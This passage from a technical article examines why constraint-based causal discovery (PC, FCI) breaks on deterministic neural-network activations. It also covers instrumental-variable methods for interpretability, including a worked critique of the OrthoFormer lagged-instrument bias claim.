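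Running KCI on those 50,000 tokens would also take a lot of memory. Each kernel matrix would have 2.5 billion entries and take up 20 GB in double precision, and KCI needs several of them. The random-wave tests or the GCM are the realistic choices at this scale.

The number of tests also grows quickly, since a thousand SAE features form 499,500 pairs. If every pair were independent, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 25,000 false rejections. Zhang and colleagues used a level of 0.001 as a rough correction in a small study of house prices, but that level would still produce about 500 false rejections here. A level of $10^{-7}$ would keep the chance of even one false rejection near 5%, but a permutation test would then need about ten million shuffles per pair, and researchers have mostly checked the approximations behind KCI's p-values at levels like 1% and 5%. Testing each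 pair conditional on each of the other 998 features, one at a time, takes nearly 500 million tests. Stricter levels also make the tests miss more real dependence, which is a particular problem for constraint-based methods such as the PC algorithm.

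## Constraint-based causal discovery and the problem of deterministic networks

The best-known algorithm for constraint-based causal discovery is PC, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991. PC assumes the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency, and it treats every test result as correct.

### The PC algorithm on five variables

Suppose a table records five yes-or-no facts about a town on each of several thousand days: low air pressure, rain, street cleaning, wet streets and skidding cars. In the true graph, low pressure causes rain, rain and street cleaning each cause wet streets, and wet streets cause skidding. All these links are noisy (low pressure does not always bring rain, for example). PC works in four steps:

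1. It joins every pair of variables with an edge, which makes ten edges.
2. It deletes the edge between any two variables that test as independent, first without conditioning, then given one neighbour of either variable, then given two, and so on. Street cleaning is independent of low pressure and of rain, so those two edges go. Given rain, low pressure is independent of wet streets. Given wet streets, skidding is independent of low pressure, rain and street cleaning. The four remaining edges are the right ones, but they have no arrowheads yet.
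3. It orients colliders. Rain and street cleaning share a neighbour, wet streets, and they were independent without conditioning on it. A chain or fork through wet streets would have made them dependent, so both arrows must point into wet streets.
4. It orients other edges by elimination. If skidding caused wet streets, wet streets would be a collider between rain and skidding, and conditioning on it would not have separated them. The arrow must run from wet streets to skidding.

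PC returns the edge between low pressure and rain without an arrowhead because none of its orientation rules determines the direction. The graphs with either direction imply the same independences, so they form an equivalence class.

The deletion step takes little compute when each variable has few neighbours. *How PC Can Discover "Constitution"* (Glymour, Ramsey and Wang, 2023) describes a related algorithm that recovered more than 90% of a simulated graph with a million variables, with 10% false positives. Each variable in that graph had only two neighbours on average, whereas a transformer is much denser. To keep one of the 39 edges into an attention head in layer 20, PC has to test that edge conditional on every subset of the other 38 inputs, which takes about 275 billion tests.

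### What FCI changes

The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm does not assume causal sufficiency. It starts like PC but also conditions on some variables that are not neighbours, because searching only among neighbours can give wrong results when there are hidden common causes, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), FCI requires significantly more computation than PC and still assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and correct test results.

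FCI returns a partial ancestral graph, in which each end of an edge has an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that the data do not determine whether it does. An edge with two arrowheads indicates a hidden common cause.

In the weather example, FCI marks the edge between rain and wet streets with a circle at rain and an arrowhead at wet streets. These marks mean that wet streets do not cause rain, but rain may cause wet streets, or something unmeasured may cause both. FCI still orients the other edge definitely, from wet streets to skidding. If a hidden variable caused both wet streets and skidding, wet streets would be a collider between rain and that variable, so conditioning on wet streets would have left rain and skidding dependent.

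### Why exact functions break PC

Let X, Y and Z be units in successive layers of a network. X counts the sports terms in a text, up to a maximum of three, and takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Y fires when X is at least 2. Z matches Y on 90% of texts and does the opposite on the other 10%, and some unrelated part of the text determines which. The true graph is X → Y → Z.

| X | Y | Share of texts on which Z fires |
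|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 1 | 90% |

Y and Z agree on 90% of texts, so they are strongly dependent. But Y always fires when X is 2, and Y is also constant at every other value of X. A variable that never changes is independent of everything, so Y and Z are independent given X, and PC deletes the true edge between them. PC is right to delete the edge between X and Z, because X adds no information about Z once Y is known, but the two deletions together leave Z with no edges.

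Casini and Baumgartner (2023) point out in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution* that every deterministic chain violates faithfulness in this way. Glymour and Ramsey defend PC against other criticisms in *How to Discover Composition with the PC Algorithm* but accept this one. The error is easy to notice in this example because a graph in which Z has no edges implies that Y and Z are independent, and they are not.

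Several causes can together produce the same failure. Suppose a sport feature fires exactly when a player-name feature or a score feature does, and a later unit takes input only from the sport feature. The later unit is independent of the player-name and score features given the sport feature, and it is also independent of the sport feature given those two, because they fix the sport feature's value. PC therefore removes the edges between the later unit and all three features. Casini and Baumgartner make the argument with a vote by show of hands, where raising either hand counts.

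Sums cause a further problem because they are what Casini and Baumgartner call reversible. If G = A + B, then A and B determine G, and G and B also determine A. The residual stream consists of sums like this. Given the stream before and after an attention layer, the layer's output is constant, so PC can separate it from the inputs that produced it and from everything it affects later.

PC can sometimes recover the correct arrows even when one variable is an exact function of others. Glymour and colleagues simulated a composite that was present exactly when five independent parts were all present, and PC recovered all five arrows from 1,000 cases. But the composite had no effects in the graph, and they concede that finding the effects of such a composite is "chancy". In a neural network, by contrast, nearly every activation has effects in later layers, and few activations are independent of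 each other.

### Simulations with one exact variable

Casini and Baumgartner also measured how much a single exact relation worsens PC's results. They were responding to the philosopher Alexander Gebharter, who had proposed treating the part-whole relation as a deterministic kind of causation and using PC to discover which parts make up a mechanism. Their test case was an amplifier with two transistors. The input I affects the transistors' gains, A and B, and all three affect the distortion S in a loudspeaker. The total gain G is a weighted sum of A and B. Three extra variables, one acting on each of A, B and S, provide colliders that help PC orient edges.

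They generated 1,000 data sets in which G was an exact function of A and B, and another 1,000 in which G had its own noise. Each data set contained 10,000 observations. Conditions were otherwise favourable, with linear relations, independent Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. They ran PC at the 5% level with Fisher's Z, a standard test of partial correlation, and then with RCIT, a fast kernel test that uses random Fourier features.

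| | Fisher's Z, G exact | Fisher's Z, G noisy | RCIT, G exact | RCIT, G noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False edges, as a share of edges drawn | 25.0% | 8.2% | 26.8% | 20.3% |
| False orientations, as a share of edges drawn | 29.7% | 11.6% | 30.0% | 24.1% |
| True arrows recovered | 68.8% | 58.7% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

With Fisher's Z, one exact variable out of eight tripled the share of false edges. PC drew a false arrow from G to S in 71.5% of data sets when G was exact, and in 1.3% when it was noisy. Given A and B, an exact G is constant, so PC should have deleted this edge, but Fisher's Z failed to detect the independence. It relies on the partial correlation

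$$\rho_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{AB}-\rho_{AC}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{1-\rho_{AC}^2}\,\sqrt{1-\rho_{BC}^2}}.$$

If C determines A linearly, $\rho_{AC}$ is 1 or −1 and the partial correlation formula becomes zero divided by zero. Rounding errors can then produce what looks like a strong correlation. RCIT recognised more of these independences, but it missed most of the true arrows. Its error rates were also high when G was noisy, so determinism explains only a small part of them.

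The error rates depend on which graph counts as true. Casini and Baumgartner granted Gebharter's assumption that the total gain has no causes or effects apart from its parts. In *Constitution and Causal Roles* (2019), which reports an earlier and slightly smaller simulation, they scored the same results both with and without this assumption. The share of false edges was 16.4% under Gebharter's assumption but 2.9% if the total gain lies on a causal path from input to distortion. The second assumption suits a transformer better, because later layers read the sum in the residual stream and not its separate terms. But PC kept the edges to and from G only because the test missed an independence that was in the data, and a more accurate test would have made PC delete them.

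The 2019 paper also proposes a remedy, which the 2023 article leaves out. The researcher splits the variables so that no set contains both a whole and its parts, and runs PC on each set separately. Any part that lies on a directed path from the whole's known causes to its known effects then counts as a component of the mechanism. In Casini and Baumgartner's simulations, false edges fell to 0.4% in the set with the total gain and 1.4% in the set with the transistors. But PC found the path through the first transistor in only 61.5% of data sets and the path through the second in only 42.5%.

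This remedy would deal with sums in the residual stream, because a researcher knows exactly which outputs add up to which total. It would not deal with the determinism of the layers themselves, because no layer in a network has noise of its own. In the simulated amplifier, removing either G or its parts removed the determinism because every variable except G had its own noise.

### D-separation and adapted algorithms

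If a researcher already knows which variables are exact functions of their causes, a modified version of d-separation, written D-separation with a capital D, predicts the extra independences. *Bayes-Ball* (2013) defines the set of variables that a conditioning set K determines. The set starts as K and grows by adding any deterministic variable whose direct causes are all in the set, until no more can be added. D-separation then applies the ordinary d-separation rules as if the researcher had conditioned on the whole set. In the sports example, X determines Y, so conditioning on X amounts to conditioning on Y too, which separates Y from Z.

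*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) gives an equivalent procedure that rewires the graph. For each deterministic variable outside the conditioning set, it replaces the variable's outgoing arrows with arrows from its direct causes. In the chain X → Y → Z, where Y is deterministic, the arrow from Y to Z becomes an arrow from X to Z. This makes X a fork between Y and Z, so conditioning on X blocks the path between them.

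D-separation uses only the fact that causes determine their effects, not the function that relates them. It therefore misses independences that arise because any term of a sum can be recovered from the total and the other terms. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, note that it was unclear whether D-separation captures every independence in the data. *Factored space models* (2024) proposes a different criterion, meant to stay correct for any deterministic function of the variables. Both criteria derive independences from a known structure, whereas causal discovery has to infer the structure from independences.

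One algorithm for deterministic data is PCD, Clark Glymour's variant of PC. If the only conditioning sets that separate two variables make one of them certain, PCD keeps the edge between them and marks it as uncertain with a question mark. In the sports example, it would correctly delete the edge between X and Z and mark the edge between Y and Z as uncertain. But if Z copied Y on every text, and Y copied X, it would mark all three edges as uncertain. PCD also assumes that all other independences are faithful. Casini and Baumgartner show that this assumption fails in the amplifier, where the total gain and the input can together separate the distortion from the two transistors that cause it. PCD would then return a wrong graph that fits the data, so the researcher would have no sign of the error.

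Yang and colleagues review several other adaptations of PC and greedy search. These adaptations detect deterministic relations by running extra independence tests or measuring how much uncertainty about one variable remains given others. Most of these studies do not establish which graphs their algorithms can identify, and they do not allow for hidden common causes.

Yang and colleagues' method allows for both determinism and hidden causes, but it assumes a linear model with independent sources of variation. It must also recover how these sources mix in each variable, which is possible if, for example, the sources are not Gaussian. Finally, it requires every effect to contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. The link from X to Y in the sports example violates this condition because all of Y's variation comes from X. The linearity assumption also fails for most of a transformer's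 interesting computation.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing their tests carefully. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, pool data from several places, such as river catchments, and add a variable that labels the place. The label determines every fixed property of a place, such as its altitude, so conditioning on it would hide altitude's effects. Their algorithm therefore tests for effects of the recorded properties first, then conditions on the properties found to have effects and tests for any remaining effect of the label. This works because the deterministic relations are known and few, whereas those in a neural network are known but determine every activation.

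### Conditioning on a whole layer or on a few units

A researcher testing whether two activations in later layers are independent has to choose what to condition on. The full residual stream at layer 10, at all positions, determines every activation in layers 11 and above. *Bayes-Ball* gives the general result that a set of variables determines another variable exactly when that variable is independent of everything given the set. Any two later activations are therefore independent given layer 10, even if one directly affects the other.

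In practice, a kernel test or the GCM may still reject this independence because of regression error. A perfect regression on layer 10 would leave zero residuals for both activations, so any residuals that remain are entirely regression error. The test result therefore depends on the quality of the regressions, not on how the two activations are connected.

Conditioning on only a few units leaves the others as hidden common causes. Suppose A and B are in the same layer, so neither can affect the other. Both receive input from the same 100 upstream units, which are independent with variance 1. A is the sum of all 100, while B adds 80 of them and subtracts the other 20. Suppose a researcher then conditions on more and more of the upstream units, keeping the ratio of added to subtracted units at four to one as long as possible.

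| Units conditioned on | Remaining variance of A and of B | Remaining covariance | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Conditioning on 90% of the common causes does not weaken the spurious association between A and B, and conditioning on all but one makes it perfect. The association disappears only after conditioning on all of them, but this also makes A constant, which hides its real effects in later layers. PC can also lose true edges from the upstream units to A. Given B and the other 99 upstream units, any one upstream unit is constant, so PC can judge it independent of A and remove the edge.

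Gebharter had considered a version of the second option, applying PC only to incomplete sets of parts. According to Casini and Baumgartner, he rejected it because the missing parts usually affect several of the remaining variables, which violates causal sufficiency. FCI allows for such hidden common causes, but in a densely connected network nearly every pair of activations has some. A correct FCI graph would then be full of circles and double-headed arrows, and a researcher could learn little from it about which activations affect which.

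Even a perfect causal discovery algorithm applied to single neurons would at best rediscover the computation graph. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) makes the same point about interventions on individual neurons, which reveal links to all downstream neurons. A useful graph would have to leave out weak links or group neurons into larger variables.

### Cancelling paths and weak effects

Faithfulness can also fail without any exact relation between activations, if components cancel each other's effects. Suppose an attention head in layer 5 writes a signal X, and a component Z in layer 8 cancels most of it by writing −0.98X plus variation of its own. An output Y adds the two. The net effect of X on Y is 0.02, and if X and the rest of Y each have variance 1, their correlation is also about 0.02. With 5,000 texts, a test at the 5% significance level misses this dependence about 70% of the time.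 Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 20,000 texts.

When the test misses it, X and Y appear independent and both depend on Z, so PC also makes Z a collider and wrongly draws an arrow from Y back to Z. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, note that exact cancellation among three variables cannot be detected from independences, because the wrong graph fits them perfectly. In a neural network, however, the order of the layers shows that this arrow is wrong.

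A standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation almost never happens if the strengths of the causal effects are random draws from a continuous distribution. The weights of a trained network are not random draws, though, and training may favour components that offset each other's errors. Near-cancellation can also do as much harm as exact cancellation in a finite sample. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) describes a stricter condition, strong faithfulness, under which every partial correlation that should not be zero must be larger in size than

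$$\lambda \approx \sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}$$

for $p$ variables and $n$ samples. With 1,000 features and 10,000 texts, $\lambda$ is about 0.026, so the correlation of 0.02 would violate the condition. The number of partial correlations that have to satisfy it also grows rapidly. Three variables have 6 possible conditional independences, and ten have 11,520. In the worst high-dimensional cases, the number of variables can grow only more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size, and the natural logarithm of a million is just 14.

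Some algorithms are designed to detect violations of faithfulness. *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* (2022) describes Conservative PC, which leaves an edge unoriented when the tests around it conflict. But Conservative PC still assumes that no conditioning set separates a cause from its direct effect, and exact functions violate that assumption.

Marx and colleagues weaken the faithfulness assumption to cover cases like exclusive-or, where Y fires when exactly one of two units does. If the two units are independent and each fires half the time, Y is independent of each separately, so PC deletes every edge in its first round of tests. Their method tests a variable against pairs of others and can find the joint dependence. Identifying which of the three variables is the effect requires information beyond the data, which the order of the layers would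 provide.

### Variables that are whole vectors

The examples so far used single numbers, but an attention head's output or a residual-stream state is a vector. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to handle vectors, mainly for use with climate data.

The component-wise approach treats every coordinate as a separate variable. For two 4,096-dimensional vectors, it must test almost 17 million pairs of coordinates, even before conditioning on other variables, and the resulting edges may point in inconsistent directions. The coordinates of one vector may also be exact or nearly exact functions of each other, so the problem of determinism can recur within a single layer.

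Aggregation first reduces each vector to one or a few numbers, such as an average or its leading principal component (the direction in which it varies most). This can discard the information that links the vectors. Ninad and colleagues give the example of two vectors linked only through their second principal components, a link that an analysis of the first components would miss. Aggregation can also add false edges. If layer 5 affects layer 7 only through the stream at layer 6, conditioning on one component of layer 6 does not block the influence that runs through the others, so the PC algorithm keeps an edge from layer 5 to layer 7.

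Ninad and colleagues prefer to test each vector as a single variable. This avoids both problems but requires conditional independence tests in high dimensions, where existing tests are least reliable. When aggregation is unavoidable, they propose scores that measure how well the aggregated variables agree with the independences among the original vectors, and a procedure that adjusts the aggregation to improve the score. Even with a perfect vector test, determinism remains a problem for complete residual-stream states, because the state at one layer determines the state at the next.

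### Can noise, coarser variables or layer order help?

Glymour and colleagues argue that determinism is rarely a problem in empirical science, because measured variables usually have unmeasured causes that make them vary. They cite a study that applied a modified PC algorithm to light reflected from desert rocks. Its results matched expert judgments about the presence of carbonates in 15 of 20 samples. A network's activations lack this natural source of noise, but a researcher could add some.

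Adding noise to the recordings does not work well. Suppose X, Y and Z are exact copies of one another in successive layers, each with variance 1, and each recording has independent noise with variance 0.1. Given the recording of Y, the recordings of X and Z then have a partial correlation of 0.48, so PC keeps a false edge between X and Z. Conditioning on a noisy recording of Y does not remove all of Y's influence, and neither does conditioning on an imperfect probe.

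Adding noise inside the network while it runs is sounder because later layers then respond to the noise. If each layer copies the previous one and adds independent noise of the same size, the partial correlation of Y and Z given X is 0.71, however small the noise. PC would therefore keep the true edge between Y and Z. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, only a ten-thousandth of Y's variance remains after regression on X, and the regression error has to be much smaller than that. Larger noise makes the regression easier but may change what the network does. Either way, the researcher is intervening on the network and could measure the effect of each disturbance directly, without a discovery algorithm.

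A second option is to use coarser variables, such as a few concepts, and leave out most of the activations. The parts of the text that these variables do not capture then act as noise. Glymour and colleagues likewise advise removing variables that are exact functions of others, because conditioning on them can make PC fail. Using coarser variables makes determinism less likely, but any omitted variable could be a hidden common cause, which Glymour and colleagues list among PC's most serious limitations. The choice of variables also matters more than the choice of algorithm, and this is equally true of methods that infer graphs from attention matrices or learn them by optimisation.

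The order of layers is known with certainty without any testing. It rules out every backward arrow, and FCI can use it as background knowledge by forbidding certain edge marks. But it cannot restore an edge that a test has deleted, such as the edge between Y and Z that PC removes in the sports example. Even with the order known, data alone cannot identify direct causes, because the complete states at layers 10 and 11 each fully determine an activation in layer 12.

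Researchers can also use layer order to check a method's error rate. Two units that a layer computes in parallel cannot affect each other, so any edge PC draws between them is false. A researcher can include many such pairs and count the false edges without knowing anything else about the true graph. This check detects only false edges, so a method that deleted every edge would pass it.

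## Instrumental variables for hidden states

When two activations share 100 common causes, conditioning on 90 of them can leave the spurious correlation as strong as before, and conditioning on all 100 can leave no variation in the activations to correlate. Instrumental variables avoid this problem because they don't require the researcher to record the common causes. The researcher instead has to find an instrument, a variable that changes the supposed cause and is unrelated to the common causes.

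Medical researchers use genetic variants as instrumental variables. People with high cholesterol differ from other people in diet, income and much else, so their higher rate of heart disease could have many explanations. But people inherit their genetic variants by chance at conception, and some variants raise cholesterol. As *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025) explains, comparing people with and without these variants resembles a randomised trial.

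Ordinary regression can also give badly wrong estimates of causal effects in language models. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected the ten SAE features with the largest regression coefficients on each task, then steered the model along each feature's direction to measure the effect on the answer. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects, though selecting the largest coefficients exaggerates this gap. Depending on the setting, between 21% and 50% of the coefficients had the wrong sign, and 50% is no better than chance.

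### The ratio estimator and two-stage least squares

Let $X$ be the supposed cause and $Y$ the outcome, with

$$Y = \beta X + e,$$

where $e$ contains everything else that affects $Y$. Least squares regression of $Y$ on $X$ estimates $\beta + \mathrm{Cov}(X,e)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$, which is wrong whenever a hidden cause $U$ affects both $X$ and $e$. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, list three conditions that an instrument $Z$ must satisfy:

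- Relevance: the distribution of $X$ changes with $Z$.
- Exclusion: $Z$ affects $Y$ only through $X$.
- Exogeneity: $Z$ is independent of the hidden cause $U$.

Exclusion and exogeneity together make $Z$ uncorrelated with $e$. Taking the covariance of both sides of the equation with $Z$ then gives $\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y) = \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,X)$, and so

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,X)}.$$

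Relevance ensures that the denominator of the ratio estimator is not zero. Suppose $Z$ and $U$ are independent with variance 1, $X = Z + U$, and $Y = 0.5X + U$, where $U$ might be how formal a text is. Least squares gives $2/2 = 1$, twice the true effect. The ratio estimator gives the true effect, $0.5/1 = 0.5$, and doesn't require measuring $U$.

Two-stage least squares extends this to several instruments. The researcher regresses $X$ on the instruments, then regresses $Y$ on the predicted values $\hat X$, which contain only the part of $X$ that the instruments explain. With one instrument, $\hat X = \pi Z$ for some coefficient $\pi$, and regressing $Y$ on $\hat X$ gives the ratio again. *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses neural networks to learn nonlinear features for both stages.

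The control function method reaches the same answer by keeping the residual $R = X - \hat X$ from the first stage and regressing $Y$ on both $X$ and $R$. In the example, $R$ is exactly $U$, so the second regression recovers $Y = 0.5X + U$.

### What each check can detect

Relevance is the easiest condition to check. The first-stage F-statistic tests whether the instruments predict $X$. With one instrument whose correlation with $X$ is $r$, it equals $(n-2)r^2/(1-r^2)$. A correlation of 0.05 gives an F of 2.5 with 1,000 texts and 25 with 10,000. The usual rule of thumb is an F of at least 10, although freeCodeCamp's *instrumental variables for llm routing in python* notes that, according to later work, this threshold is too permissive in some settings.

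A large F is not evidence for or against exclusion, but a weak instrument increases the bias from any violation of exclusion. If $Z$ moves $X$ by $\pi$ and also affects $Y$ directly by $\delta$, the ratio estimate is biased by $\delta/\pi$. A direct effect of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the estimate when $\pi = 1$, and 0.5 when $\pi = 0.1$.

The Hausman test compares the instrumental estimate with the least squares estimate:

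$$H = \frac{(\hat\beta_{IV} - \hat\beta_{LS})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_{IV}) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_{LS})}.$$

A large $H$ is evidence of confounding if the instrument is valid. An invalid instrument can also make the two estimates differ, and the test cannot distinguish between these cases.

Overidentification tests need more instruments than causes. Each instrument gives its own estimate of $\beta$, and the test rejects when the estimates differ by more than sampling noise would explain. Such a difference means that at least one instrument is invalid or that the effect varies between texts. The test doesn't detect invalid instruments with similar biases, because their estimates are also similar.

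Pearl's instrumental inequality can expose a bad instrument without a second one, provided the variables are discrete. Suppose $Z$ is a randomly assigned prompt format, $X$ is whether a unit fires, and $Y$ is whether the model refuses. With format 0, the unit fires and the model refuses on 70% of texts. With format 1, the unit fires and the model does not refuse on 60%. If the format affects refusal only through the unit, each text either leads to refusal when the unit fires or does not, whatever the format. At least 70% of texts would have to lead to refusal and at least 60% would have to not, which is impossible. In general, a valid instrument requires

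$$\sum_y \max_z P(X{=}x, Y{=}y \mid Z{=}z) \le 1 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Many invalid instruments satisfy this too. It's also awkward to apply to activations, which are usually continuous. Sorting an activation into "high" and "low" can itself break exclusion, because $Z$ may move the activation within a category and so change $Y$ without changing the recorded $X$.

*Evaluating Instrument Validity using the Principle of Independent Mechanisms* (Burauel, 2023) proposes a test for linear models without such inequalities. The test assumes that causal models are modular, so that the mechanism producing the cause carries no information about the mechanism producing the outcome. It was accurate in simulations and supported a well-known economic study that used distance to a college as an instrument for education. The assumption is doubtful for a neural network, since training adjusts all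 the layers together to reduce one loss.

### OrthoFormer's lagged hidden states

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that all the randomness in a trained network comes from the input unless the researcher also draws interventions at random. A trained network therefore has few natural instruments. Any instrument that varies naturally is a property of the text, and it has to be unrelated to everything else in the text that affects the outcome.

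Signals inside the network also have this problem. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) models the output of an attention layer as an outside input to the residual stream, then tests how far this assumption is from the truth. In GPT-2 small, some direction of the attention output had a correlation of 0.82 with a function of the stream's current state. In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation was about 0.95. Subtracting the part of the output that the state predicts removes this correlation but also changes the quantity the analysis estimates.

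Luo (2026), in *OrthoFormer*, posted in March 2026, proposes building instruments into the architecture. To estimate how the hidden state at one position affects the state at the next, OrthoFormer uses a state from further back as the instrument. Luo analyses one coordinate at a time with the model

$$h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \gamma U_t + \eta_t, \qquad U_t = \rho\,U_{t-1} + \nu_t.$$

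Here $w$ is the effect to estimate, $U_t$ is a hidden confounder with persistence $\rho$, $\gamma$ is its weight, and $\eta_t$ and $\nu_t$ are independent noise. (Luo writes $\gamma$ as a product of two constants.) Least squares overestimates $w$ when $\rho$ is positive, because $U$ affects both $h_{t-1}$ and $h_t$. The instrument is $h_{t-k}$, with lag $k \ge 2$.

The network has three parts. A standard transformer encoder produces the hidden states. An attention module with a lag mask then lets position $t$ read only from positions $t-k$ and earlier. The third part is a neural control function with two stages. The first-stage network predicts the confounded state from the masked attention output, and the second-stage network predicts the target from that prediction, the residual and the instrument.

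During training, OrthoFormer detaches the gradient of the first-stage residual, so second-stage errors can't adjust the first stage through it. Without detachment, the first stage would learn whatever helped predict the target, and its residual would no longer isolate the confounded part of the state. Luo found that removing the detachment lowered the prediction loss but spoiled the causal estimate, and calls this a "neural forbidden regression".

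Including the instrument in the second stage is questionable. In a linear model with one instrument, the first-stage prediction is an exact multiple of the instrument, so no regression can separate their coefficients. A neural first stage can separate them only through its nonlinearity, so the estimate depends on having the right nonlinear form. *Weak instrumental variables due to ignored nonlinearities in panel data* (2025) proves that a related control function estimator is equivalent to an ordinary instrumental estimator with a learned instrument. A flexible first stage may strengthen an instrument without making it valid.

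### When a longer lag increases the bias

Luo states that the instrument's bias is below that of least squares for every $k \ge 2$ and shrinks in proportion to $\rho^k$. The proofs are in an extended version available on request. Luo's own equations, however, are enough to calculate the bias in a large sample:

$$\text{bias}_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_{t-k}, \varepsilon_t)}{\mathrm{Cov}(h_{t-k}, h_{t-1})}.$$

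The numerator does shrink in proportion to $\rho^k$. But the denominator measures how well the instrument predicts $h_{t-1}$, and it shrinks too.

With noise variances of 1, let $c = \gamma^2/[(1-\rho^2)(1-w\rho)]$, and let $\Gamma_j$ be the covariance between states $j$ steps apart. The numerator is $\rho^k c$, and the denominator is $\Gamma_{k-1}$, which follows from

$$\Gamma_0 = \frac{1 + \gamma^2/(1-\rho^2) + 2w\rho c}{1-w^2}, \qquad \Gamma_j = w\,\Gamma_{j-1} + \rho^j c.$$

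For $w = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, these give $c = 4.63$, $\Gamma_0 = 9.98$ and $\Gamma_1 = 8.69$. Least squares has a bias of $0.8 \times 4.63/9.98 = 0.371$, and the lag-2 instrument has a bias of $0.64 \times 4.63/8.69 = 0.341$. The table repeats the calculation for longer lags and two other settings, and none of these figures come from Luo.

| Setting | Least squares | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Very long lags |
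|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5, ρ = 0.8, γ² = 1 | 0.371 | 0.341 | 0.324 | 0.315 | 0.300 |
| w = 0.5, ρ = 0.8, γ² = 0.1 | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.230 | 0.252 | 0.300 |
| w = 0.8, ρ = 0.5, γ² = 1 | 0.097 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0 |

The claim is false in the setting with weak confounding ($\gamma^2 = 0.1$), where the instrument is worse than least squares at $k=2$ and gets worse with each further lag. With $\gamma^2 = 1$ and the same $w$ and $\rho$, the instrument helps, but its bias never falls below 0.3. When the confounder is more persistent than the state's own dynamics ($\rho > w$), distant states are related mainly through the confounder. The estimate then tends to $\rho$ instead of $w$, leaving a bias of $\rho - w$.

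The bias shrinks geometrically when $\rho < w$, but more slowly than Luo states. For $w = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, each extra lag eventually multiplies the bias by $\rho/w = 0.625$, not by 0.5.

In all three settings, moving from lag $k$ to lag $k+1$ reduces the bias exactly when the estimate at lag $k$ is above $\rho$, counting least squares as lag 1. For $w = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the least squares estimate reaches 0.8 when the confounder's weight $\gamma$ is 0.6, so lagged instruments reduce the bias when $\gamma$ is above 0.6 and increase it when $\gamma$ is below. A researcher with real data would not know $\rho$ or $\gamma$, and so could not tell which case applied.

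Shao and colleagues also use earlier states as instruments, to learn an expert's policy from recorded demonstrations. They assume that the confounding noise has a finite horizon, so that noise at time $t$ is independent of noise $k$ steps earlier, which makes the instrument exogenous. OrthoFormer's confounder has no such horizon, because $U_t$ always keeps a fraction $\rho^k$ of $U_{t-k}$. Shao and colleagues also prove that a longer horizon weakens the instrument.

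### Why OrthoFormer passes its own tests

All of OrthoFormer's experiments use synthetic data from the one type of process described by the equations above. Luo reports that the bias fell with every increase in lag and that the first-stage F-statistic fell about tenfold for every two extra lags. Luo also tested the second-stage residuals for correlation two steps apart (an AR(2) test). The p-values were above 0.1 at every lag, which Luo took as confirmation that the instrument was approximately exogenous.

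But the simulation makes the errors correlated. With $w = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, the true errors $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon_{t-2}$ have a correlation of 0.47. The researcher can only test the residuals from a fitted model, and a biased coefficient removes most of the correlation from them. If the fitted coefficient is the least squares value of 0.871 instead of the true 0.5, residuals two steps apart have a correlation of only 0.015. With 1,000 time steps, that is about half a standard error from zero, so an AR(2) test would usually not reject the least squares fit, even though its coefficient is biased.

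Other checks would not have helped much. In the same setting, the instruments at lags 2 and 3 give estimates of 0.841 and 0.824, both more than 60% too high, and an overidentification test would need a lot of data to distinguish them. With $\gamma^2 = 0.1$, least squares gives 0.669 and the lag-2 instrument gives 0.702. A Hausman test on enough data would reject the least squares estimate, and a researcher who followed the usual advice would then switch to the lag-2 estimate, which is less accurate.

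Luo acknowledges that real hidden states have dense, nonlinear dynamics and that the trained model does not provide $w$ as a readable coefficient. Using lagged states in an ordinary language model raises two more problems. An attention head at position $t$ can read directly from position $t-2$, which violates exclusion, and a document's subject and style can persist throughout, which makes $\rho$ close to 1.

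Learning an instrument from data does not avoid this problem. *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations* (2026) trains a network to split recorded features into confounding and instrumental parts, which reduced bias in partly simulated data. It also warns that the learned instrument may not be valid if the data contain no true instrument.

### A random steering dose as an instrument

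Researchers can create their own instrument by drawing a dose $D$ of 0 or 1 at random for each text and adding $D$ times a steering vector $v$ to the residual stream. Randomisation guarantees exogeneity, and researchers can check relevance by measuring how much the dose changes the feature of interest, but exclusion remains in doubt.

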